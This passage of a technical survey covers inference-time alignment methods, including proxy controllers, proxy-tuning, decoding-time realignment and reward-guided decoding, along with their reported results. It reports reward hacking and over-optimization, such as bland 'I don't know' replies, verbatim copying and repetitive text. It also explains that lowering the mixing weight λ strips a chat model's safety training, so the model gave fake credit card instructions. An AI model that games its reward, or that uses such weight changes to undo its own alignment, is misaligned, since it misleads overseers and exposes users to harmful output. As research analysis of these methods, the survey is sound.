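According to the paper, the two loosest thresholds can produce irregular text. At a threshold of 0.0001, a response about a US ban on Huawei and ZTE starts out readable but ends by repeating "Digital Security". It still scored −1.93 on the reward model, better than the average for that threshold, which makes it a clear example of over-optimization. The paper doesn't state which threshold produced the main results.

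### The experiment on Alpaca-7B

Zhu and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on responses from GPT-3.5. They took prompts from a standard set of human preference data, removed those related to safety, and kept 36,000 for training and 1,899 for testing. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of the original Alpaca model. The proxy won 63.24 percent of comparisons, full RLHF 61.24 percent and DPO 42.65 percent. Best-of-N with 32 responses did better than all three.

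If GPT-4 judged all the test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the proxy's lead over RLHF could easily be due to chance. The two methods look equal here, which is impressive only if the RLHF baseline was strong. The DPO baseline was clearly weak, since it lost to the model it started from. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest token. They give training settings for the proxy but not for either baseline, so it is hard to tell whether the RLHF baseline was weak too.

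The reward model is also weak. It is right only 62 percent of the time, and training against such a noisy signal could hide real differences between methods. The success of best-of-32 suggests that both the proxy and RLHF left room for improvement. The safety prompts were removed, so the experiment provides no evidence about refusing dangerous requests or about over-refusal.

### What 0.5 GB leaves out

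The paper reports that the proxy has 0.03 billion trained parameters, compared with 13.35 billion for RLHF, and needs 0.5 GB of GPU memory, compared with 198.87 GB. The memory figures appear to leave out the frozen models. Training the proxy also requires running the 7B language model and a 7B reward model, which together take about 25 GB, and Zhu and colleagues used two 40 GB GPUs. Including RLHF's frozen models brings its total to about 224 GB, so the proxy reduces memory use about ninefold, not 400-fold, before counting activations.

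LoRA can save about as much, since PPO with shared backbones also needs only two 7B models in memory, or even one. The LoRA adapter that Sun and colleagues trained on LLaMA 7B had 16.7 million parameters, fewer than the proxy's 30 million. The proxy's remaining advantage in training is that gradients never pass through the large model, so there is no need to store its activations.

Unlike a merged LoRA adapter, the proxy adds computation during generation. It judges a token from a hidden state that includes that token, so the large model has to process every token it proposes. An accepted token requires no extra pass, because the model would have to process it anyway to continue the text, but each rejected token wastes one. The example above would take 2.08 passes on average instead of one. Zhu and colleagues report no generation speeds, but Zhang and colleagues found that their proxy accepted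 the top-ranked token 66 to 74 percent of the time on a 1B model, which implies at least 1.26 to 1.34 passes per token. Processing several candidates at once would save time but not computation.

### The follow-up on Llama 3 and Mistral

Zhang and colleagues come closest to repeating the result on newer models. They trained proxies for seven Llama 3 and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their proxy has three layers and about 4 million parameters, and the pool contains at most 50 candidate tokens. In place of the threshold, the proxy must accept the last candidate if it has rejected all the others. They added a KL penalty, kept the safety prompts, and used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

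Zhang and colleagues measure the share of wins minus the share of losses. On three datasets, the proxy led RLHF by an average of 16 to 21 points and DPO by 9 to 15. However, the same two models that supplied the training reward also scored the responses, and a response won if it scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With no human judges and no independent language model, this test can't detect over-optimization.

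The DPO and RLHF baselines look weak again. When Zhang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences, the proxy led the untuned Llama 3.1 8B by 24 points, DPO by 28.5 and RLHF by 43. Apparently DPO and RLHF had made the model worse, even as scored by the reward model.

The proxy also reduced helpfulness. On Mistral 7B v0.3, with the weighting that Zhang and colleagues preferred, it gained 51 points in harmlessness and lost 17 in helpfulness on one dataset. On another, it gained 65 in harmlessness and lost 43 in helpfulness. Some of that loss is appropriate because many prompts ask for harmful things, but the researchers did not test for over-refusal.

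A proxy trained on Llama 3.1 8B gave Mistral 7B v0.3 a 14-point lead over the untuned Mistral model, compared with 9 points from a proxy trained on Mistral itself. This is hard to explain, since independently trained models encode text differently and a proxy trained on Llama's hidden states should get little information from Mistral's. Part of the gain may come from something simpler, such as how often the proxy rejects the most likely token. The missing control with random rejections would also help test this.

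### Multiplying probabilities instead of vetoing tokens

A year before Proxy-RLHF, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, steered a frozen model without discarding its probabilities. They ran a small language model beside the large one, multiplied the two models' probabilities for each token, and rescaled:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{large}}(t)\,p_{\text{small}}(t).$$

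Reinforcement learning trains only the small model, using the reward for the combined output. Lu and colleagues call the small model a policy adapter, but it counts as a proxy here because it adds nothing inside the large model.

If the small model gives the earlier tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined probabilities are about 0.39, 0.58 and 0.03. B overtakes A, as it did with the veto, but C stays rare because the large model gave it a low probability, whereas the veto gave it 18 percent.

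Multiplication also fits the theory better. If the small model's probabilities are proportional to exp(V/β), where V is the prefix value, the product is exactly RLHF's target distribution, so the small model only has to learn the correction. *Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this.

Lu and colleagues first tested the method on prompts that tend to draw offensive continuations. They sampled 25 continuations per prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score from each prompt. The average was 0.527 for GPT-2 Large, 0.218 after PPO on all its weights, 0.196 after another RL algorithm called Quark, and 0.138 with the small model added. In this test the small model was a second copy of GPT-2 Large, so the method trained no fewer parameters than PPO did. The same toxicity classifier supplied the reward and scored the results.

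GPT-3 was too expensive to run during training, so the researchers trained the proxy with a GPT-2 model that imitated GPT-3, then attached it to the real one. Toxicity fell from 0.275 to 0.101. People who compared outputs on 100 prompts found the steered version less toxic 18 percent of the time, plain GPT-3 less toxic 5 percent of the time, and no difference in the rest. When asked to write a sentence using given keywords in order, GPT-3 succeeded 37 percent of the time on its own, 73 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 89 percent with the proxy. Lu and colleagues put the cost at $28.59, against $156.82 for fine-tuning, but their figure covers only the GPT-3 outputs used to train the imitation model, not GPU time. Nobody ran full RLHF on GPT-3 for comparison.

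Like other RL-trained models, the proxy was prone to reward hacking. With a reward for safety alone, a chatbot drifted toward bland replies such as "I don't know", and with a reward for faithfulness to a source text, it often copied the text word for word. Adding rewards for coherence and engagement reduced both problems. The method also requires access to the large model's logits, and on GPT-2 it took 0.08 seconds per sentence instead of 0.03.

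Kim and colleagues tried the same multiplication on newer models, with GRPO and rewards for correct answers. Their experiment is the best available comparison with full fine-tuning, although it doesn't involve human preferences. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 24.7 | 33.7 |
| With untrained small model (1B or 1.5B) | 25.5 | 35.2 |
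| With trained small model | 33.3 | 42.7 |
| LoRA | 25.6 | 38.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25.4 | 40.3 |

The control with an untrained small model shows that most of the gain comes from training. The proxy's lead over the other methods is less convincing. All the methods used the same learning rate, which was probably far too low for LoRA, and the LoRA and full fine-tuning runs had a KL penalty that the proxy's runs did not. Full fine-tuning was also unstable, with sudden jumps in gradient size. On Llama, it scored 65.1 percent on GSM8K with the random sampling used in the table but 77.3 percent with greedy decoding, nearly the same as the proxy's 77.5. With a 7B Qwen model, the proxy averaged 49.7 and full fine-tuning 48.9, a difference within the noise.

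A trained proxy can probably match full fine-tuning on mathematics, but it isn't especially efficient. The small models were a third to a half the size of the 3B models they steered. A training step took 6.3 seconds, compared with 7.9 for full fine-tuning and 4.7 for LoRA. Generation took 58 percent longer per token than with the frozen model alone, though having one model draft tokens for both to check cut the increase to 6 percent. The two models also need matching vocabularies. When Kim and colleagues used a Llama proxy to steer a Qwen model through an approximate translation between their tokens, average accuracy fell from 35.6 to 18.3.

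### Other controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Later researchers have trained small controllers to act on a frozen model in other ways. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) used PPO to train a two-layer network that reads the hidden state at each token and picks one feature to amplify. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into more interpretable parts. On Gemma 2 2B, the controller raised MMLU accuracy by 3.3 points to 55.6 percent, but nearly all of that gain came from fixing the answer format. Restricting the model to the letters A to D, without the controller, gave 55.2 percent.

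Cho and colleagues also compared their trained controller with steering without it, a kind of control that the Proxy-RLHF papers lack. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the model scored 41.5 percent with no steering, 45.4 percent when a random feature was amplified, 48.0 percent with the most active feature and 49.1 percent with the trained controller. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the controller had learned.

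Other controllers act once per reasoning step instead of once per token. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one that chooses how each step begins, for instance with "Wait, let me verify". On the MATH-500 benchmark, it cut a 7B reasoning model's token use by 57 percent, but accuracy fell from 92.6 to 85.2 percent. On a harder competition test, it cut token use by 37 percent and accuracy rose from 51.3 to 60.0 percent. Much of the effect came from supervised training on example decisions, and RL then added about 3 points on each test. *MetaCtrl* (2026) trains a similar controller with GRPO alone, rewarding correct and concise answers.

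The recent work closest to Proxy-RLHF is *The Path Matters* (2026), which adds a small controller to a frozen diffusion language model. Diffusion language models fill in many positions in parallel instead of writing from left to right. The controller decides which of the model's proposed tokens to accept now and which to leave for later. Its main version learns from recorded examples of good decisions. The researchers also tried RL with a preference reward model, as Zhu and colleagues had done, and found it much less stable when the controller started from scratch. Even with a pretrained controller, the RL version usually needed more decoding steps and gave mixed results on mathematics and coding.

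## Shifting a large model's predictions with a small tuned pair

Proxy-tuning steers a large model with two small ones, one tuned and one untuned. Like the multiplication method of Lu and colleagues, it changes the large model's probabilities at every token. But Lu and colleagues trained their small model on rewards for the combined output, whereas proxy-tuning requires no training with the large model and can use small models that are already available. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) tested it on Llama 2 in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Proxy-tuning closed nearly all of the gap to Meta's 70B chat model on following instructions and avoiding toxic text, but only about half on arithmetic word problems.

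### Adding what tuning changed

Three models read the same text: the large untuned model, a small tuned model, and the small model as it was before tuning. Each gives a logit $z$ to every possible next token, and the method combines them:

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{tuned}} - z_{\text{untuned}}).$$

The term in brackets is the offset. Suppose the large model gives three tokens the logits (2, 1, 0), which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The small model's logits are (1.5, 0.5, 0) before tuning and (0.5, 1.5, 0) after it, so the offset is (−1, +1, 0). Adding the offset changes the large model's logits to (1, 2, 0) and its probabilities to 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If tuning doesn't change the small model's logits, the offset is zero and the large model's prediction stays the same.

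Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) had already used this formula in *DExperts*, with a multiplier on the offset, to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned one model on harmless online comments and another on toxic ones, and added twice the difference between their predictions to the large model's. Before adding it, they discarded the large model's unlikely tokens so that the offset could not promote nonsense. The highest toxicity score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.527 to 0.314. The model tuned on harmless comments scored 0.485 on its own, so most of the improvement came from the contrast between the two tuned models.

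Full RL did better on what appears to be the same test. In later experiments by Lu and colleagues, PPO lowered toxicity from the same 0.527 to 0.218. However, PPO was trained on the toxicity score used in the test, while the DExperts pair was trained only on labeled comments.

### The small pair's log-ratio as a reward

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, derived the same formula from RLHF's objective and called the method emulated fine-tuning. Like DPO, the method relies on the fact that the log-ratio between an optimally tuned model and its reference model equals reward divided by β, up to a constant for each prompt. A small tuned model and its untuned version can therefore stand in for the reward model. Emulated fine-tuning puts this log-ratio into the large model's formula in place of r/β:

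$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{untuned}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The formula is exact for whole responses if tuning brought the small model to its optimum. Mitchell and colleagues add that any tuned model is optimal for some reward, namely the log-ratio of its probabilities to those of the untuned model. The formula therefore applies to every pair, including pairs that never went through RLHF, but the implied reward may not be the one the developer wanted.

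Rescaling over all possible responses is infeasible, so in practice the method works token by token, which makes it inexact. The correct adjustment for a token is V/β, where the prefix value V depends on how the large model would finish the response. The small pair's log-ratio instead contains the V for the small model's continuations. The two values agree when the token ends the response, but they can differ at earlier tokens if the two models would continue the prefix differently.

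Suppose there are two ways to start a mathematics problem. With the easy method, both models reach the right answer half the time. With the hard method, the large model succeeds 90 percent of the time and the small one 10 percent. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.5, RLHF on the large model should make the hard method 1.6 times as likely relative to the easy one. The small pair's offset makes it 0.39 times as likely, because the small model has learned to avoid a method it usually fails at, and the offset steers the large model away from that method even though the large model usually succeeds with it.

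This suggests the method should work well when a token's value is clear almost immediately, as with a polite opening or a refusal, and less well when that value depends on a long stretch of work.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly used the formula to study what tuning and pretraining each contribute. On a scale where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1, a large base model steered by a small pair scored nearly 0.7 on factual accuracy, averaged over Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models. It gained less in helpfulness, which tended to improve more when a large pair steered a small base model. Knowledge therefore seems to come with the large base model, while part of the helpfulness comes only from tuning at full size. GPT-4 judged the responses, and it agreed with crowd workers only 61 percent of the time on whether a response contained a factual error. When the researchers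 checked 30 of the disagreements, they sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent.

### Llama 2 and the 88 percent average

In the main proxy-tuning experiment, Liu and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 2 70B with the 7B chat model and its untuned version. Meta had trained its chat models with supervised learning and RLHF, so this is a rare comparison with full RLHF at this model size. The last column shows the share of the gap between the untuned and chat 70B models that steering closed.

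| Test | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B chat | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM word problems, accuracy | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

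Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closes 88 percent of the gap on average (87 percent using the rounded scores in the table). On word problems, the steered model scored 32.0, about 20 points below the chat model's 51.8. The average is still high because proxy-tuning closed 121 percent of the gap on written answers, which offsets much of that shortfall, and 100 percent on ToxiGen, a test that the 7B chat model already passes.

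The choice of starting point also makes the method look better. The untuned 70B model mostly fails to address the question, so any steering that gets it to answer produces a large gain. But anyone who can use proxy-tuning already has the 7B chat model. Measured from that model's scores, steering closes 70 percent of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 31 percent on word problems and 27 percent on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

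The steered model was more truthful than the 70B chat model only in its written answers. These were true 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for the chat model, and were only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights directly may damage some of a model's knowledge. In the multiple-choice version of the same test, the chat model scored 9 points higher. Some of the steered model's advantage may come from style, because in a similar experiment with the 13B model, steering most strongly promoted words from phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

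Fine-tuning on single tasks gave a similar contrast between knowledge and reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained 7B models on trivia questions and on word problems, used each to steer the 70B model, and also trained the 70B model directly on each task. On trivia, steering did almost as well as direct training, scoring 62.7 against 63.1, while the small model scored 55.8. On word problems, the small model scored 40.6, the steered model 53.9 and the directly trained model 67.9, so steering improved on the small model by only about half as much as direct training did. This fits the argument about prefix values, since trivia answers are a few words long and worked solutions are much longer.

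Code was the weakest area. Steered by a 7B model that Meta had further trained on Python, the 70B model solved 70.7 percent of the problems in CodexEval and 50.6 percent in DS-1000, while Meta's own 70B code model solved 89.2 and 67.6 percent. The 7B code model by itself solved 68.9 and 53.6 percent, so on DS-1000 the steered 70B model did worse than the small model that steered it. Liu and colleagues think that a larger general-purpose model adds little once a small one has specialized.

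A small pair can improve a large model even when both small models are less accurate than the large one. Llama 2 7B answered 28.4 percent of multiple-choice questions about recent news correctly, and 37.2 percent after it was tuned on news articles. Steering GPT-3.5 with this pair raised its score from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. The researchers retrieved those articles using the test questions, though, so a realistic update would probably help less.

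### Adjusting the strength

A multiplier on the offset controls how strongly the small pair steers. On TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2. Truthfulness rose across that range, while informativeness peaked at 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. Mitchell and colleagues used two small tuned models, one trained to be helpful and one to be harmless, and gave their offsets weights that added to one. Changing the weights moved the model smoothly between the two goals without retraining, and steering a 70B model instead of a 7B one improved the whole range of trade-offs.

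The multiplier has an exact meaning when the pair has the same size as the model it steers. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, begin with a reference model and an aligned version trained with some β. A model trained with β/λ would multiply the reference probabilities by exp(λr/β), which is the aligned model's reweighting raised to the power λ. Therefore

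$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}.$$

For a single token, this means adding λ times the aligned model's logits to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the aligned model, and values above 1 approximate a weaker KL penalty than the one used in training.

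In the two-response example from the first section, the reference model gave the good response with probability 0.2, and alignment at β = 0.5 raised it to 0.65. The probability becomes 0.93 with λ = 2, the same as if training had used β = 0.25, and 0.40 with λ = 0.5.

Mixing token by token is again only approximate, because halving β more than doubles V/β when the outcome is uncertain. The first section compared token A, which leads to reward 1 or 0 with equal probability, with token B, which always leads to 0.5. At β = 0.5, the aligned model picks A with probability 0.61. Mixing with λ = 2 raises this to 0.70, but a model trained at β = 0.25 would pick A with probability 0.79.

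The approximation worked well in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then used mixing to imitate six values of β between 0.2 and 0.01 and trained a separate model at each value. The win rates of the mixed and retrained models largely agreed, even for λ above 1, and both showed that β = 0.1 was too high. A developer could therefore use mixing to find a good β and then retrain once at that value, which avoids running two full-size models for every user. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead trains a single model to reproduce the mixed probabilities.

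Large values of λ degrade the output. On a task that required rewriting arguments in natural prose, λ = 2 reduced invented content, but λ = 5 led the model to copy the arguments word for word and lose coherence. It isn't clear how much of this the approximation causes, since a model trained with such a small β might over-optimize in the same way. Small values of λ weaken the effect of safety training. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7B chat model advised against it at λ = 1, offered a general overview at λ = 1/6 and gave instructions at λ = 0. Anyone who controls λ can therefore undo a model's alignment without training anything.

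The strength also needs tuning when the offset doesn't come from a pair of models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) takes its offsets from a table of word statistics. Control over the text was best at a strength of 1.5 and declined gradually above and below that.

### Choosing tokens by the ratio alone

As the multiplier λ grows, the reference model's own ranking of tokens matters less, until only the ratio between the aligned and reference probabilities counts. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit and picks the token with the highest ratio. It considers only plausible tokens, meaning those to which the aligned model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token.

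Suppose a DPO-trained model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, and its reference model gives them 0.70, 0.15 and 0.01. The ratios are about 0.86, 2 and 5. The third token has the highest ratio, but its probability under the DPO-trained model is below the cutoff of 0.06, so the method picks the second. Ordinary greedy decoding would pick the first, although preference training made that token less likely. Berdoz and colleagues see this as the main benefit, because RLHF's optimal policy keeps the reference model's tendencies and the ratio removes them.

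The method did very well when reward models scored the responses, but less well with other judges. On a 3B Llama model, a reward model scored the method's responses above those from greedy decoding in 72 percent of comparisons, while human raters preferred them in 58.7 percent. The lead among human raters could be partly luck, since it rests on at most about 125 judgments, assuming an even split among the four baselines. On a 0.6B Qwen model trained on another dataset, the corresponding figures were 84 percent for the reward model and 44 percent for GPT-4. These differences look like over-optimization, which is unsurprising because the method removes most of the restraint the KL penalty provides.

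Larger models gave more convincing results. A GPT-4 judge preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding from the same DPO model in 71.5 percent of comparisons for OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and 75.2 percent for the version with 13 billion. It preferred alignment-aware decoding to emulated fine-tuning with a same-size pair in 58.1 and 55.8 percent of comparisons, respectively. Berdoz and colleagues found mixed results with models trained by PPO and limit their claims to DPO, so the method is better seen as a way to improve a DPO model's output than as a replacement for full RLHF.

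### Carrying long reasoning to larger models

Since 2025, several groups have used small pairs to transfer the long reasoning, with backtracking and self-checks, that models learn through RL or training on worked solutions. *RAST* (2025) takes the offset between a small model's predictions before and after RL. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called ThinkLogit to steer Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table includes two 32B models trained directly on such solutions, and its last column averages six tests of mathematics, science and code.

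| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model | 16.2 | 18.8 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 33.1 |
| 32B alone | 14.6 | 8.3 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| 32B steered | 22.5 | 19.2 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| 32B trained on 1,000 solutions | 32.9 | 25.4 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| 32B trained on 800,000 solutions | 45.8 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

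The steered model beat both of its components on average, but it closed only 45 percent of the gap to the model trained on 1,000 solutions and 30 percent of the gap to the one trained on 800,000. The true gaps may be wider, because the researchers cut off every response at 8,192 tokens, which probably lowered scores most for the models with the longest reasoning. Training on 1,000 examples is not very expensive, so steering makes most sense when nobody can train the large model.

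Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch between the two models by training the small one further with DPO. Some preference pairs favored the small model's right answers over the large model's wrong ones, and others favored the large model's right answers over the small model's wrong ones. The average rose by only one point, to 43.5. Mathematics scores improved, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 54.1 to 52.4, perhaps because all the preference pairs were about mathematics.

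ThinkLogit was also more sensitive to steering strength than the Llama 2 results suggest. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues measured 57.2 percent on the AMC competition problems for the 32B model alone and 62.2 percent with the full offset. Half the offset gave 36.6 percent and one and a half times the offset gave 41.9 percent, both far worse than no steering. The half-strength offset apparently disrupts the model's usual short solutions without getting it to reason properly at length. Steering from the first token instead of after a 100-token warm-up lowered the score to 50.9 percent.

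The evidence on offsets from RL is more limited. A 1.5B model trained with RL raised the 32B model's scores by 2.9 points on each AIME test, and another raised the scores of an already trained 32B reasoning model by 1.7 and 2.9 points. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain is less than one extra problem. Zhang and colleagues did not run RL on the 32B models for comparison.

In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) make that comparison for models that reason about images. They steered 32B and 72B Qwen models with half the offset from a 7B pair. In the results below, the tuned half of the pair is VL-Rethinker-7B, and the RL columns show its 32B and 72B counterparts, which were trained directly with RL.

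| Test | 32B alone | 32B steered | 32B with RL | 72B alone | 72B steered | 72B with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 74.7 | 78.1 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| MathVerse | 53.8 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| MathVision | 38.4 | 39.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 43.9 |
| R1-Onevision-Bench | 49.4 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| MMMU | 67.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 68.8 |

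At 72B, steering produced between 24 and 60 percent of RL's gain on the first four tests. On MMMU, which depends more on knowledge, neither steering nor RL made much difference. Xiao and colleagues highlight a case in which steering beat RL on MathVision by 40.8 percent to 40.5, a lead of about nine questions out of 3,040. That result used the best of three small reasoning models, and the same small model lowered the 72B model's score from 38.1 to 36.2.

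A smaller experiment suggests that how the small model is trained matters more than how good it is. Xiao and colleagues trained a 2B model on spatial questions, once with supervised learning and once with GRPO. The supervised model scored higher on its own (61.0 percent against 58.4), but using it to guide a 7B model barely changed the larger model's accuracy (62.5 percent against 62.7). Guidance from the GRPO model raised that accuracy to 66.3 percent, compared with 63.4 percent from supervised training of the 7B model itself. One possible reason is that RL mostly reweights what a model already does, while supervised training also teaches it the wording of its examples, which is of little use to another model.

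None of these tests cover safety. Huang and colleagues found that s1.1-32B, the model trained on 1,000 solutions in the ThinkLogit comparison, answered harmful questions much more often after that training. It is still unclear whether an offset from a reasoning model has the same side effect.

### When the vocabularies differ

Adding logits only makes sense if all three models divide text into the same tokens. The small pair can come from a different model family, but it has to share the large model's vocabulary. Otherwise the tenth entry in one list of logits might stand for "cat" and the tenth in another for a comma.

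One solution is to match each token with the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues did this to steer Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models with their Qwen pair, which raised all three models' accuracy on MATH-500, by up to 25.9 points. But such matching is not reliable. Kim and colleagues' approximate translation between Llama and Qwen tokens roughly halved accuracy.

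*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by having every model predict bytes, the units in which computers store text (an English letter takes one byte). If the text so far ends in "hypot", the current token might extend past that point, as part of a word like "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse". The method finds all the valid token sequences that cover the text, groups them by the byte that comes next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Here "hypothesis" counts toward "h" and "hypotenuse" toward "e". Since all the models now predict over the same set of bytes, the proxy-tuning formula works again, though generating text byte by byte is slower.

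Hayase and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of OLMo 2 1B models:

| Test | Llama 8B untuned | OLMo 1B tuned | Llama 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The gain on GSM8K is impressive because the untuned model had five worked examples to follow, so its low score was not merely due to using the wrong format. The MMLU result is less clear because the untuned model scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. On AlpacaEval 2, the test closest to what RLHF is for, the steered 8B model did no better than the 1B model that steered it. Hayase and colleagues did not compare the steered model with a directly tuned Llama 8B, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of full training the pair provided.

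## Choosing each token with a reward model

Proxy-tuning steers a large model with two versions of a small language model, one tuned and one untuned. A developer who has a reward model can steer with that instead. The exact rule from the first section multiplies the large model's probability for each candidate token by exp(V/β), where V is the prefix value of the text ending in that token. An ordinary reward model doesn't supply V, because it scores finished responses and V depends on how an unfinished response might continue.

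The methods in this section differ mainly in how they estimate V. ARGS applies an ordinary reward model directly to the unfinished text. Controlled Decoding trains a second model to predict the final reward, and Transfer Q* generates a continuation of each candidate token and scores the result. GenARM uses a reward model that scores each token individually. GenARM and a later method, LLMdoctor, match or beat DPO in several published tests. Fewer tests compare these methods with reinforcement learning, and the results are less favorable to them.

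### Scoring unfinished text as if it were finished

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li introduced ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search) in 2024. At each position, it takes the large model's likeliest tokens, typically ten, and appends each one to the text so far. The reward model scores each result as though it were a complete response, and ARGS computes

$$\log \pi_{\text{large}}(t) + w\, r(x, \text{text so far} + t).$$

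It then picks the token with the highest total, or samples a token with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. The weight $w$ corresponds to 1/β, and the reward model's score is used in place of V.

Rashid and colleagues criticized this substitution later the same year. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the problem as a poor match between training a reward model on full responses and using it to score prefixes. The training loss compares only finished responses, so two reward models could fit the preference data equally well and still give completely different scores to the first three words of an answer. Even a reward model that sensibly scored a fragment as a very short answer would give ARGS misleading scores, because the beginning of a good answer is usually a bad answer on its own.

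Suppose someone asks whether the mushrooms in their garden are safe to eat, and the large model is equally likely to start with "No" or "That". "No" is the whole reply, and it earns a reward of 0.5. "That" always leads to "That depends on the species" and advice on identifying them, which earns 1. As a complete reply, though, "That" is nonsense, and the reward model gives it −1. With β = 0.5, the two rules sample very differently:

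| First token | Score as a complete reply | Reward of the finished response | Probability under ARGS | Probability under the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| That | −1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with ARGS on AlpacaEval 2, where responses are fairly long. ARGS produced gibberish at the usual weight of 1.5, so they had to lower the weight to 0.4. Even then, its text often became incoherent as responses got longer.

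Prefix scores do carry some useful information, however. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran ARGS on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct with newer reward models, and it raised the average reward on both datasets tested. On one of them, Qwen's average rose from 2.76 to 3.23 and Llama's from −0.24 to 1.87. The same reward model steered the text and produced these averages, so the gains show that its scores for partial responses are related to its scores for finished ones. They are weaker evidence that people would like the responses better.

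### Learning to score a prefix

The most direct fix is to train the reward model on unfinished responses. Rashid and colleagues do this in PARGS, assuming that people who prefer one response to another would also prefer its prefixes. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this need not be true. A response can start badly and recover, or two responses can share their first paragraph and differ only in the last sentence.

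Controlled Decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need that assumption. It trains a prefix scorer to predict the reward that the large model's finished response will get. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the large model writes ten responses to each training prompt and the reward model scores them. At the last token of a response, the scorer's target is the actual reward. At every earlier token, the target is the average of the scorer's own predictions over possible next tokens, weighted by the large model's probabilities, so information about the reward passes back from the end of the response to earlier tokens.

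The result is an estimate of the average reward, which is slightly different from V. When rewards vary little compared with β,

$$V \approx \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\beta}.$$

Controlled Decoding leaves out the second term, so it undervalues tokens whose outcome is uncertain, and the error grows as β shrinks.

Reward-augmented decoding (Deng and Raffel, 2023) is mainly designed to reduce the computation needed for scoring. Its reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can reuse its computation on earlier tokens as the text grows.

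Transfer Q* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) avoids scoring prefixes by completing the response. For each of ten candidate tokens, a model writes the rest of the response and an ordinary reward model scores the completed text. This takes a lot of compute, so the implementation that Xu and colleagues tested writes only 20 more tokens per candidate. The reward model is then scoring unfinished text again, though it sees more of the response than it does in ARGS. Even so, this version took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with about 8 seconds for ARGS.

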